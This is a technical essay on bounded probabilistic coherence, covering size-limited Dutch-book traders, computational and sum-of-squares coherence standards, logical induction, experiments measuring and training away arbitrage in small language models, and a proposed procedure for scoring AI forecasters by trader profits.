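Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proposes counting only size-k traders, whose bets at one moment involve at most k logically related claims. A size-2 trader can bet on a claim and its negation, or on two wordings of the same claim. A size-3 trader can also bet on A, B and "A and B", or on three comparisons such as "Ann is older than Bob", "Bob is older than Carl" and "Ann is older than Carl". Under Dragonevskiy's definition, a model understands a set of words to degree (k, ε) if no size-k trader can guarantee a profit above ε per unit of stake on claims that use those words.

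His ladder theorem describes what such traders can find. For each permitted group S of at most k claims, take the reasoner's prices on that group alone and measure their distance from the nearest coherent prices, again by the largest gap on any claim. Then

best size-k profit = max over S of distance(prices on S, coherent prices on S).

The proof applies the equality between arbitrage profit and this distance to each group. So no Dutch book of size k can profit against a reasoner exactly when her prices are coherent within every permitted group of k claims. Raising k can only add groups, so it never lowers the arbitrage profit. When k is large enough that the whole list of claims forms one permitted group, the standard is full coherence.

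For any fixed k, a computer can check every group of k claims for a Dutch book in polynomial time, because the number of groups in a list of n claims grows no faster than nᵏ and each group needs only a small linear program. A list of 1,000 claims has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, which is manageable, but it has about 8 trillion groups of five, so only small values of k are practical for a long list.

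The polynomial bound also assumes that the checker knows which truth values can occur together in each group. This is obvious for "rain" and "no rain", but finding out whether a single complicated formula can be true is the satisfiability problem again, so even a group of one claim can be hard to check. Dragonevskiy avoids this problem by permitting only groups that are instances of a listed rule of inference, such as negation or transitivity.

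That restriction makes the standard usable, but it lets small faults add up to a large one. Suppose a reasoner prices 99 claims, each of which implies the next, and her prices fall by a cent at a time from 0.99 for the first claim to 0.01 for the last. A trader who bets on two neighboring claims makes 0.005 per unit of stake. A trader who bets on the first and last claims makes 0.49, also with two bets, but he has to know that the first claim implies the last, which takes 98 steps of reasoning. The number of claims in a book is therefore a poor measure of how hard the book is to find.

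Dragonevskiy proves a general limit on this accumulation. Suppose a derivation has n steps, each step uses up to m extra premises priced at 1 − ε or more, and the prices break the rule at each step by at most δ. Then the doubt about the conclusion (1 minus its price) exceeds the doubt about the first claim by at most n(mε + δ). The chain of 99 claims has no extra premises, so the limit is 98 × 0.01 = 0.98, which her prices reach. He adds that a model overconfident in a conclusion is open to a Dutch book, but that is true only if some rule also caps the conclusion's price. If A implies B, prices of 0.60 for A and 0.99 for B are coherent, because B can be true without A.

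Another limit of the standard is that it allows a price of 0.90 for "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" as well as a price of 0.10, because no rule on the list connects that digit to anything else the reasoner has priced.

### Books that small traders miss

Both the fixed list of checks and size-2 traders could miss a Dutch book on three rival candidates. Suppose the reasoner prices a $1 bet on each candidate at 50 cents. Her prices pass every two-claim test, because any two add up to $1, which is coherent if one of those two candidates is certain to win. But a bettor who sells her a third of a bet on each candidate collects 50 cents and pays out at most 33 cents, so he is guaranteed a profit of about 17 cents per $1 of total stake.

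The same thing can happen at any size limit k. If the reasoner prices k + 1 mutually exclusive claims at $1/k each, any k of the prices add up to exactly $1, so no size-k trader can make a guaranteed profit. But a trader who sells 1/(k + 1) of a share in every claim collects $1/k and pays out at most $1/(k + 1), for a guaranteed profit of at least $1/(k(k + 1)). With more claims at the same price, and still one share sold in total, the guaranteed profit grows toward $1/k.

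| Largest group tested (k) | Price of each claim | Hidden profit with k + 1 claims | Hidden profit with 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.323 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.033 | 0.190 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.090 |

An evaluator can expose some of these books by asking more questions instead of testing larger groups. Suppose a reasoner prices four exclusive candidates, A, B, C and D, at 1/3 each. These prices pass every three-claim test. The evaluator then asks for the price of "A or B wins". The prices of A and B require it to be 2/3, but the prices of C and D require it to be at most 1/3. Whatever price the reasoner gives, a size-3 trader can now make at least 1/18 per unit of stake. The reasoner's best answer is 0.50, which is 1/6 too low for the first requirement and 1/6 too high for the second.

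The dominance argument also works at each level, because the prices that pass that level's tests form a convex set that contains every possible outcome. A reasoner who corrects only the faults that involve a few related claims, by moving to the nearest point in that set, is therefore still better off, whatever the outcome.

### One claim in two wordings

Dragonevskiy argues that the usual way of training language models, which teaches them to predict the next piece of text from what came before, produces a particular size-2 fault. Suppose two authors each wrote half of the training text, and the first always asserts some claim while the second always denies it. The first writes formally 80% of the time and the second 20%. A perfect predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.80 when the question is formal and 0.20 when it is informal, because style is evidence of who is writing. A bettor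 can buy a share in the claim at 20 cents and sell one at 80, keeping 60 cents whether or not the claim is true, or 0.30 per unit of stake.

More training data would not help, since this predictor is already perfect. The obvious objection is that treating style as evidence is not irrational. Dragonevskiy replies that a user's choice of wording is not evidence about the claim, so a system that answers questions should give both wordings the same price. That is a reasonable demand of a product whose developer intends the two wordings to mean the same thing. The theorem applies less directly to real chatbots, because developers train them further after they have learned to predict text.

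### Results with small language models

The evidence that the standard is useful for language models comes from a single preprint by Dragonevskiy, which no outside expert has reviewed. The models in it have 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Dragonevskiy wrote down his measures and thresholds before running the main experiments, but he kept the dated files himself instead of depositing them with an independent registry.

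The first experiment covered 600 groups of related claims. Some were about real capitals, mountains, rivers and people's ages, and others were about invented people and objects. The models answered in three formats: yes or no in Russian, true or false in English, and a numbered choice in Russian. Dragonevskiy derived a model's probability for a claim from the probabilities it gave to the possible first words of its answer. The median profit within one format was below 0.05 for every model, and he had decided to end the project if that happened.

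| Model | Median profit within one format | Mean profit across two formats | Claims with a cross-format profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

He accepted this null result and then looked for faults that the median did not show. The last two columns come from that later search, so they suggest a hypothesis more than they confirm one. A cross-format profit above 0.25 means the model's probabilities for the same claim in Russian and English differed by more than 0.50. The smallest model also did very badly on negation in Russian, with a median profit of 0.472 out of a possible 0.50.

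The 7-billion-parameter model's faults were mostly in a few subjects. The median profit against it was zero for capitals and ages, but 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. Dragonevskiy concludes that the model's answers depend on the format mainly when it hasn't learned the facts.

Some apparent faults were measurement errors. In the first run, one lettered option began with the same letter as the Russian word for "true", which reversed some answers, so he discarded that run. The numbered-choice format barely agreed with the other two, and he left it out of the cross-format figures. His routine data filter missed these problems, and he noticed them only because the cross-format profits were suspicious. Anyone who reports a Dutch book against a language model needs to rule out this kind of error first.

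### Training against the trader

Dragonevskiy next trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions, with a penalty equal to the profit of the best size-2 trader. The trader could bet on a claim and its negation or on one claim in two formats. On new claims, the median profit from betting on a claim and its negation fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for models trained only on the facts. But two of the four runs collapsed, and those models did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. Some of their answers were close to 0.50, and others were extreme and consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth.

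The next experiment added a penalty for inaccuracy, based on the Brier score, on claims with known answers. The table gives averages over runs.

| | Untrained model | Facts only (10 runs) | Facts and trader (4 runs) | Facts, trader and accuracy penalty (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit, negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Mean profit across formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
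| Mean profit, transitivity (not trained) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.0015 |
| Correct answers, new facts | 55% | 83% | 79% | 85% |
| Correct answers, chains of comparisons | 73% | 94% | 70% | 91% |

This version passed every test that Dragonevskiy had set in advance, but it only just passed the stability test, which required at least eight of the ten runs to avoid collapse. Exactly eight did. Besides the accuracy penalty, he made two other changes. He gave the trader's penalty less weight and kept the best version of the model from each run. Four more runs at the original weight remained accurate, so the lower weight probably doesn't explain the result, but selecting the best version may have helped.

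A further experiment removed the trader and kept the accuracy penalty. The cross-format profit was then 0.137, no better than with training on facts alone, so the trader was responsible for the improvement in cross-format profit. For negation, the accuracy penalty alone cut the median profit from 0.282 to 0.118, and the trader accounted for the rest of the reduction. The combined method also cut the cross-format profit on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family, from 0.125 to 0.061.

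In his prediction about the ladder, Dragonevskiy expected a model trained against size-2 traders to become more coherent on new examples of the same patterns but not on patterns with three claims. But the profit from transitivity, a three-claim pattern, fell in all ten runs, to less than half its level in the untrained model. The ladder theorem concerns what traders can win, not how a model generalizes, so this result does not contradict it. The transitivity profit was also already tiny in the untrained model.

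Correcting the untrained model's answers by moving them to the nearest coherent prices was less reliable. It raised the share of correct answers from 53% to 61% on negation pairs but lowered it from 50% to 47% on reworded pairs. Accuracy can fall even though the dominance argument guarantees a better Brier score, because the correction can move answers to the wrong side of 0.50.

The trader in these experiments was given the valid books in advance. Dragonevskiy also trained a small neural network to choose among eight bets, four genuine books and four decoys. One kind of decoy paired a claim with the negation of an unrelated one. The network's only inputs were the prices and surface features, such as shared words and signs of negation. It learned to put 75% of its budget on the genuine books, up from about 50%. A model trained against this network became about as coherent as one trained against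 the exact trader. This is encouraging, but picking from eight prepared bets is much easier than finding a Dutch book in ordinary text.

The method was less stable on the 7-billion-parameter model. The negation profit fell from 0.118 to zero, but accuracy on new facts dropped to 51% in one of four runs. Four later runs with adjusted penalty weights all stayed accurate, which suggests that developers would have to tune the penalties for each model size.

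### Coherence through total confidence

The near-zero profits of the larger models partly reflected overconfidence. Dragonevskiy scored each answer from 0, for a probability of 0.50, to 1, for complete certainty. The 7-billion-parameter model scored close to 1 on almost every type of question. About nine in ten answers scored at least 0.70, meaning a probability of roughly 0.95 or more, or 0.05 or less. But many questions were about invented people and objects, for which a reasonable answer is about 0.50.

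This resembles the reasoner who picks one outcome and prices everything accordingly. Her prices pass the tests on every rung, so a larger k would not expose her. Growing overconfidence may therefore partly explain why larger models seemed more coherent within one format in the first experiment. SmolLM3, however, was much more confident about real subjects than about invented ones, so the problem probably depends on a model's training as well as its size.

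### Traders limited by computing time at a single moment

MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, limits the trader's computing time instead of the number of claims. A seller posts a price f(x) for every claim x in some large family, such as all claims about digits of π. A buyer orders g(x) shares of each (negative for a sale), and every share then pays its true value F(x). The buyer's gain on the claims of length n is

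bₙ = Σ g(x) × (F(x) − f(x)).

The prices allow arbitrage if some buyer in a chosen class, such as buyers whose orders are computable in polynomial time, never loses at any length and gains at infinitely many.

MacFie thinks it makes no sense to ask for the best price of a single mathematical claim, because that price is just the claim's truth value, which a program could store in advance. He therefore judges a method of pricing a whole family of claims. This approach catches a fault that size-k traders miss. If a reasoner prices "this digit is a 7" at 0.90 for a hundred different digits of π, no pair of those prices breaks a rule of logic, but a trader can sell her all hundred claims for $90 and will probably pay out about $10.

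It is unclear whether a bounded reasoner can meet this standard. MacFie cites a 2007 theorem about satisfiability, where each claim is that some formula can be true. Unless P = NP, whenever a polynomial-time program sets the prices, some polynomial-time buyer gains more than a fixed amount at infinitely many lengths. The buyer might still lose at other lengths, so the theorem doesn't prove arbitrage. A logical inductor avoids this difficulty by using much more computing time than the traders it has to resist. MacFie's definition also refers to infinitely many lengths, so no finite set of prices can violate it.

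### Sure losses that a fast test can detect

Another proposal allows bets of any size but counts a sure loss only if a particular fast test can detect it. In *Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality*, Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues (2017) consider bets whose payoff is a polynomial in unknown numbers. Full coherence requires a reasoner to accept every bet that can't lose and refuse every bet that is sure to lose. Deciding whether a polynomial ever falls below zero is NP-hard in general. But a sum of squares never falls below zero, and a computer can test in polynomial time whether a polynomial is a sum of squares. Under the proposal, the only bets the reasoner must accept are those whose payoff passes this test, and the only sure losses she must refuse are those where the amount lost, also a polynomial, passes it.

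For example, she has to accept a bet that pays 4x⁴ + 4x³y − 3x²y² + 5y⁴, because this equals (2x² − 2y² + xy)² + (y² + 2xy)². She doesn't have to accept one that pays x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − x²y² + 1, which is always at least 26/27 but is not a sum of squares. If she takes the other side, she loses at least 26/27 whatever x and y are, yet she still counts as coherent under the standard.

The loss in this case is too easy to detect for difficulty to be a good excuse. The average of three non-negative numbers is at least the cube root of their product, so x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 is at least 3x²y². The payoff is then at least 2x²y², and it equals 1 when x²y² is zero, so it is always positive. A good student could find this argument in a few minutes. The standard thus excuses losses that one method of proof can't detect, even when another method detects them easily.

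Another fast test misses a different kind of incoherence. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019), in *Bernstein's socks and polynomial-time provable coherence*, describe two coins of unknown bias. Let l and r be the chances that the left and right coins land heads. The reasoner's average is ½ for each of l and r, ⅓ for each of l² and r², and ½ for l × r. Her average for (l − r)² is therefore ⅓ − 1 + ⅓ = −⅓, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. The test in this paper still passes her. It counts a payoff as non-negative only if the payoff can be written with no negative coefficients in the chances of the four joint results (two heads, two tails, and one of each in either order), and (l − r)² can't be written that way at the permitted degree. A sum-of-squares test would catch the fault immediately.

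Both kinds of test form ladders like Dragonevskiy's. Using higher-degree polynomials makes the test slower but catches more faults, and under suitable conditions the price limits it implies approach those of full coherence. In one example from the coin paper, the lowest possible payoff is zero, but the degree-two test guarantees only that the payoff is at least −0.5. This bound rises toward zero as the degree increases.

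Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019), in *Computational Complexity and the Nature of Quantum Mechanics*, prove that if a reasoner's accepted bets include a sure loss that the test can't detect, the only distributions that match those bets have some negative probabilities. They argue that quantum theory is a system of this kind, which is a much more ambitious claim than the betting standard requires.

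Computer scientists arrived at similar objects while studying algorithms. *Sum-of-squares proofs and the quest toward optimal algorithms* (Barak and Steurer, 2014) describes pseudo-distributions, which assign an average to every polynomial up to a fixed degree. The average of the constant 1 must be 1, and the average of a square must never be negative. Every real distribution meets these conditions, but so do some assignments that match no real distribution. Under mild conditions, some pseudo-distribution satisfies a given set of constraints exactly when no sum-of-squares proof of limited degree shows that the constraints contradict each other. De Finetti's theorem has the same form, with probability distributions in place of pseudo-distributions and Dutch books in place of proofs.

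*A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* (Barak, Hopkins and colleagues, 2016) interprets such averages as the beliefs of an observer with limited computing power. For example, a network might have 10,000 people, with each pair friends with probability one half, except that someone has secretly made 40 of them all friends with each other. The full list of friendships almost certainly determines who the 40 are, much as mathematics determines a digit of π. But known efficient methods can find such a group only if it has roughly 100 or more members. An observer who has the list but can't find the group might start by giving each person a 0.4% chance of belonging to it, then adjust for how many friends each person has.

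The conditions on squares don't by themselves favor this estimate, because certainty about the right 40 people satisfies them too. Barak, Hopkins and colleagues therefore had to construct averages that represent a bounded observer's best effort.

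## Which traders to admit when scoring an AI forecaster

An evaluator who scores an AI forecaster by how much traders can win from it must first choose the traders. The score depends on their computing time, their information, the size of their bets and how those bets settle. A bad choice can give a good forecaster a very poor score or let a useless one pass.

### Computing time

If the traders may use any polynomial amount of time, one of them can exploit any forecaster that also runs in polynomial time. Suppose a program works out the forecaster's prices for day n in time polynomial in n. Take the claim "the forecaster's price for this claim on day n is below 50 cents", with a new version for each day. Garrabrant and colleagues note that Gödel's diagonal lemma, a standard tool of logic, produces self-referring claims of this kind. The following trader then exploits the forecaster:

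1. It runs the forecaster's own program to find today's price. The program runs in polynomial time, so the trader does too.
2. It buys a share if the price is below 50 cents, which makes the claim true, and sells one otherwise.
3. It waits for the deductive process to confirm the result before it bets again. A record of the program's run proves what the price was, so the confirmation arrives after a delay that the trader can calculate in advance.

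Each bet earns at least 50 cents and risks at most 50 cents, so the trader's plausible net worth has a lower limit but no upper limit.

The rule that orders must change gradually with the price doesn't protect the forecaster from this trader, because it computes the price before writing its order. The order is then "buy one share" or "sell one share", whatever the price.

A logical inductor avoids this trap only because computing its prices takes more time than any admitted trader has. Suppose each claim is that its own price is below 80 cents. The prices approach 80 cents, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that about 80% of the claims are true over some arbitrarily long runs, but an efficient trader can't tell which ones. A trader with enough time to compute the exact prices would gain about 20 cents on each true claim and 80 cents on each false one, or 32 cents on average.

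Even without claims about the forecaster's own prices, a trader with sufficiently more computing time could exploit the forecaster. The time hierarchy theorem, a basic result in computer science, implies that such a trader can correctly answer some series of yes-or-no questions that no faster program answers entirely correctly. The trader would never lose money on that series, and it would gain at least 50 cents whenever the forecaster's price was on the wrong side of 0.50, which would happen infinitely often.

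The admitted traders therefore have to be weaker than the forecaster. A reasonable test is whether the forecaster could have run the trader within its own computing budget. If so, it could have found the mistake and corrected its price, much as the rain forecaster could have added her two prices. The algorithm for logical inductors meets this condition literally, because each day it runs all the traders it has to resist that day.

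Very weak traders would miss most faults, so the evaluator should try several limits on the traders' computing time and report their profit at each. A forecaster that loses money to a rule that adds two prices has a more basic fault than one that loses only to a large neural network.

### Private information

A limit on computing time doesn't exclude a trader who knows a secret. Suppose an examiner picks two 300-digit primes at random, multiplies them and shows the forecaster only the product. He asks the forecaster to price shares that pay $1 if the smaller prime ends in a given digit, which must be 1, 3, 7 or 9. No publicly known method factors such a number in a practical amount of time, so the forecaster sensibly prices each digit at 25 cents. The examiner buys a share in the right digit, gains 75 cents, and repeats this with new primes.

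After 100 rounds the trader has won $75, using nothing harder than multiplication. His advantage is unfair, like that of a bettor with tomorrow's newspaper. The forecaster has done nothing wrong, because each digit comes up about a quarter of the time.

The logical induction criterion excludes the examiner because a trader's rule can depend only on the day and the prices, not on a secret random choice. MacFie considers a variation that would admit him, in which the trader generates the claims at random within a time limit. The examiner could then choose the primes before multiplying them, and so produce each question together with its answer. In MacFie's main definition, the buyer and the seller both have to work from the claim alone.

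An evaluator can apply the same principle by giving the traders only information the forecaster also gets, such as the wording of the questions and the results so far. Somebody else should write the questions. The traders also shouldn't have more recent news than the forecaster. Paleka and colleagues make a similar point about accuracy, noting that a stronger model can have a worse Brier score if its training data ends earlier.

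Some profits from the primes would be fair, however. If the examiner asked only about the correct digit each time, every claim would be true. A forecaster that saw the results and still said 25 cents after 50 true claims in a row would be ignoring an obvious pattern, and a trader who knew nothing about the primes could exploit that.

### The size of the bets

A limit on losses is enough for the logical induction criterion but not for a score. Once the traders know that two claims are opposites, selling both at a total of $1.0001 carries no risk, so a loss limit doesn't restrict the size of the bet. A trader could sell ten thousand of each and make $1, or ten million and make $1,000. Every forecaster with any gap between the total price and $1 would get the same infinite score. A trader that keeps raising its stakes can win without limit even if the gaps shrink toward zero.

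The evaluator therefore needs to cap stakes as well. The simplest cap is one unit of total stake per round, as in the definition of arbitrage profit. MacFie suggests limiting how fast a trader's orders can grow and how many different claims it can bet on, to reflect practical limits on trading. Paleka and colleagues use a market maker that already limits the profit on each set of questions, and they add up the profits over all sets. A longer test then gives a larger total unless the evaluator divides by the number of sets.

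The score also depends on whether traders may reinvest their winnings. If a trader starts with $1 and always stakes everything on a guaranteed profit of 1%, it has $2.70 after 100 rounds and about $21,000 after 1,000. If it stakes only $1 each round, it has $2 after 100 rounds and $11 after 1,000. Reinvestment makes persistent faults easier to see, but the totals soon reflect compounding more than the forecaster's performance, so results from a flat stake are easier to interpret.

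An evaluator shouldn't copy the limits that traders face on real prediction markets. Suppose contracts on an event and its opposite cost 98 cents together, and the question resolves in two years. Buying both earns 2% over two years, before fees, and the second price may rise before the trader can buy that contract. Real traders also have to consider the cost of waiting, which MacFie's model leaves out. A small gap on an exchange may therefore persist because closing it isn't worth the money. These obstacles don't stop a forecaster from stating two probabilities that add up to 1, so the evaluator needs to allow only for rounding and random variation in its answers.

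### What settles a bet

For questions about events, two kinds of information can replace the deductive process. One is the answer to a question once it is available, such as who won the election. The other is a verified logical relation, for example that exactly one of two claims will be true. A relation can settle a Dutch book at once because it guarantees the profit in every remaining outcome, whereas an ordinary bet on one side can't be settled until the answer is available.

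The original deductive process can't include election results, because a computer program has to be able to produce the whole list, and no program can produce the results of future elections. The traders also don't receive the list, so they have to work out any part they need.

A simple change to the definition, giving traders the list as an input, solves both problems. A trader's rule for day n can then use every statement established by day n − 1, and its computing time may grow polynomially with n plus the total length of those statements. If the questions are about rain, for example, then on each day n the list would gain either "it rained on day n" or "it did not rain on day n". The definition of exploitation and the algorithm for finding safe prices still apply, with natural adjustments.

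The test is weaker when questions take a long time to resolve. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if each claim in a series is settled before the next one comes up, a logical inductor's average error on the series shrinks to zero. Without that feedback, they guarantee only that the average error keeps returning close to zero, and it may drift away in between. If a hundred questions all resolve in 2028, a forecaster can't learn from the first before it answers the last. An evaluator who wants to see learning should spread out the resolution dates.

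Traders also need a limit on their open bets, since they could otherwise pile up large losses before any answers arrived. A trader in one of Garrabrant and colleagues' proofs treats a claim as open until it has had time to confirm otherwise, and never holds more than one share in total across all open claims. The same rule would work for real questions.

Mistakes about logical relations are a more serious danger, because they create false profits that never stop growing. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts two events as opposites when it is possible that neither will happen. A sensible forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.30 and 0.40. A trader buys half a share in each for a total of 35 cents, expects a guaranteed payment of 50 cents, and records a profit of 15 cents. If this happened in 2 of every 100 rounds, the false profits would average 0.003 per round. That is more than the average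 arbitrage profit of 0.0021 that Andrews and Sarkar measured for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model they tested.

As a precaution, the evaluator can build the questions from templates, as Dragonevskiy did, so that the relations between them are known in advance, though templates produce less natural questions. The evaluator can also check the recorded profits against the eventual answers. If two outcomes were treated as opposites and neither happens, the trader's shares in them pay nothing and the mistake is obvious.

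### A procedure for scoring

The following procedure is a proposal that combines ideas from logical induction, consistency checks and trained traders. None of the works it draws on has tested it as a whole.

1. **Choose the traders.** The evaluator decides what they can see, how much computing time they have, and which logical relations they can use. They get a small fraction of the forecaster's computing time, and their stake is limited to one unit per round.
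2. **Prepare two sets of questions.** The sets cover different subjects and use different wording. Neither contains claims about the forecaster's own prices, because the traders will see those prices before they bet.
3. **Let the traders learn.** They practice against the forecaster on the first set, including questions that have already resolved. The evaluator then freezes their rules and decides how much starting money each one gets.
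4. **Run the test.** In each round, the forecaster prices some new questions from the second set, each in a separate session. Before the round, it receives the results of earlier rounds and the bets that the traders made. The traders see the new prices and place their bets.
5. **Keep two accounts.** One records profits that logic guarantees. The other records bets that depend on what happens, and the evaluator updates it as the answers arrive. A trader stops when it has lost its starting money.
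6. **Report the growth of both accounts beside the Brier score.** The report shows the traders' combined wealth after every round, not just the final total.

Fixing each trader's starting money in advance matters because, with enough traders, one of them will do well by luck. An evaluator who picked the most successful trader afterwards would wrongly find faults in a perfect forecaster. The traders' combined wealth still grows if any one of them keeps winning, as with the trading firm in the logical induction algorithm.

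Luck can still affect the second account. But if the prices are accurate, a trader that can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying its starting money by 20, so a very large gain is good evidence of a fault in the prices.

A trader may follow a simple rule with a sharp cutoff, such as "sell both if their prices add up to more than $1.01". Its orders don't have to change gradually with the price, because the forecaster commits to its prices first and the test leaves out claims about those prices.

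Step 4 gives the forecaster the earlier results because the logical induction criterion is about faults that persist despite a chance to learn. Without them, a language model that starts each session from scratch can't correct itself between rounds. Its losses would grow roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so the growth curve would add little to the average loss per round.

### Two forecasters with the same average

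Suppose two forecasters each price an event and its opposite in 100 rounds. Forecaster A prices both at 0.75 in four of the first ten rounds, so those pairs add up to 1.50. All its other pairs add up to 1. Forecaster B prices both at 0.51 in every round, so each pair adds up to 1.02.

A trader who sells half a share in each claim of one of A's bad pairs collects 75 cents and pays out 50, for a profit of 25 cents. Four such rounds earn $1. The same trader collects 51 cents from B and pays out 50, so 100 rounds also earn $1.

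| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Total profit after 10 rounds | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Total profit after 100 rounds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average profit per round, first 100 rounds | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Profit in rounds 51 to 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Total profit after 1,000 rounds, if the pattern continues | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Total on the market-maker measure, 100 rounds | 1.15 | 0.04 |
| Pairs above the market-maker threshold of 0.01 | 4 | 0 |
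| Guaranteed improvement in total Brier score from correcting the prices, 100 rounds | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The two forecasters are equally bad on average, but their growth curves differ. A seems to have learned from its losses, while B keeps making the same mistake. If B continues like this forever, a trader exploits it. The first 100 rounds don't prove that B will continue or that A won't relapse.

A is much worse by the other measures. The market-maker measure penalizes large gaps far more than small ones, so A's total is almost 30 times B's, and all of B's pairs pass. B would also need 2,500 rounds to lose as much accuracy to incoherence as A loses in its four bad rounds.

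For most users, A's four mistakes would probably matter more, because prices of 0.75 for both sides could lead to a bad decision, while prices of 0.51 for both would rarely change a decision. The growth of profit shows whether a fault persists but not how much harm it does, so it can only supplement a measure of accuracy.

This comparison is valid only if the questions are in random order. If A found only the first ten questions difficult, its later success would not be evidence of learning. An evaluator could check by running A again on the same questions in a different order. Large gaps that moved with the questions would show that those questions caused the early losses, while gaps that stayed in the first ten rounds would show that A was learning.

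### Constant and overconfident answers

A forecaster can avoid losing to arbitrage without knowing anything about the world. Suppose 30% of the questions in a test resolve yes. The table compares four forecasters whose probabilities for a question and its opposite add up to 1.

| Forecaster's answers | Profit from negation pairs | Simple bet against it | Average gain per share | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
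| Always 0.50 | 0 | Sell every question | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Always 0 or 1, and right 80% of the time | 0 | Bet against every answer | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Always 0.30 | 0 | None | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.10 for most and 0.90 for the rest, with accurate probabilities | 0 | None | 0 | 0.09 |

All four forecasters have a perfect score on negation. The second account catches the first two because it lets traders bet on the answers as well as on logical relations. Betting against a forecaster that assigns only probabilities of 0 or 1 is especially attractive, since a share priced at zero costs nothing and may pay a dollar. This account would help with overconfident models like the 7-billion-parameter one in Dragonevskiy's experiments.

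Neither account catches the third forecaster, which sets its price using only the overall rate at which questions resolve yes. To beat that price, a trader needs more information, such as that questions about incumbents resolve yes more often, and weak traders may not find a useful pattern like this. The Brier score immediately distinguishes the third forecaster, at 0.21, from the fourth, at 0.09.

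The Brier score isn't enough on its own either. It ranks the overconfident forecaster slightly above the one that always says 0.30, although a very simple trader can profit only from the first. A user who stakes a lot on forecasts stated as certain needs to know that they are wrong one time in five.

A forecaster can also avoid losses by refusing to name a single price. Dragonevskiy discusses forecasters that give a range, buying at the lower end and selling at the upper. A range expresses ignorance well, and traders have no Dutch book as long as some coherent set of prices fits inside all the ranges. But a forecaster that gave 0 to 1 for every question could never lose. Dragonevskiy suggests combining a reward for narrow ranges with traders who punish unjustified precision. He conjectures that the widths would settle at a reasonable level, but has not yet tested this. Until somebody does,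 a scoring procedure should require a single price.

### Training against the traders

A developer who knows the traders can train a forecaster to beat those particular traders. The ArbitrageForecaster experiments showed that consistency on one rule doesn't guarantee consistency elsewhere.

In Dragonevskiy's experiments, most of the improvement from training against one wording of negation carried over to another. He trained Phi-3.5-mini against a trader that bet on Russian sentences beginning "it is not the case that". On new claims with that wording, the median profit from negation fell almost to zero, at 0.000008. With a Russian phrase for "it is false that", which had not appeared in training, the profit was 0.0052. That is hundreds of times higher, but still only about a twenty-fourth of the 0.126 for models trained without the trader. The result is encouraging, though it covers a single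 new phrase in one model family.

A test that used only the original phrase would have missed the remaining fault, so the two sets of questions should differ in wording as well as subject. Dragonevskiy also says that the trader used in training should never carry out the final check. He would use a fixed procedure instead, with the model's weights, the ways of asking and the decision rule all settled beforehand.

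The proposed procedure trains new traders after the developer has finished with the forecaster, so they can look for weaknesses that the developer's own traders missed. The developer could still train the forecaster against similar traders beforehand, but that is only a problem if the class of traders is narrow. If the class includes many ways of finding mistakes, a forecaster that learns to resist all of them has probably become more coherent.

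The new traders can overfit too. With enough practice on a small set of questions, a trader may learn accidents of that set, such as a few subjects on which the forecaster happened to be wrong, and then lose money on new questions. If the traders do poorly on the second set, the forecaster may be sound or the traders may have learned badly. The evaluator can tell these apart by running the same traders against a forecaster with known faults, such as one that adds 0.05 to every price. If they can't make money from that forecaster, their failure to beat the real one is little evidence that it is sound.
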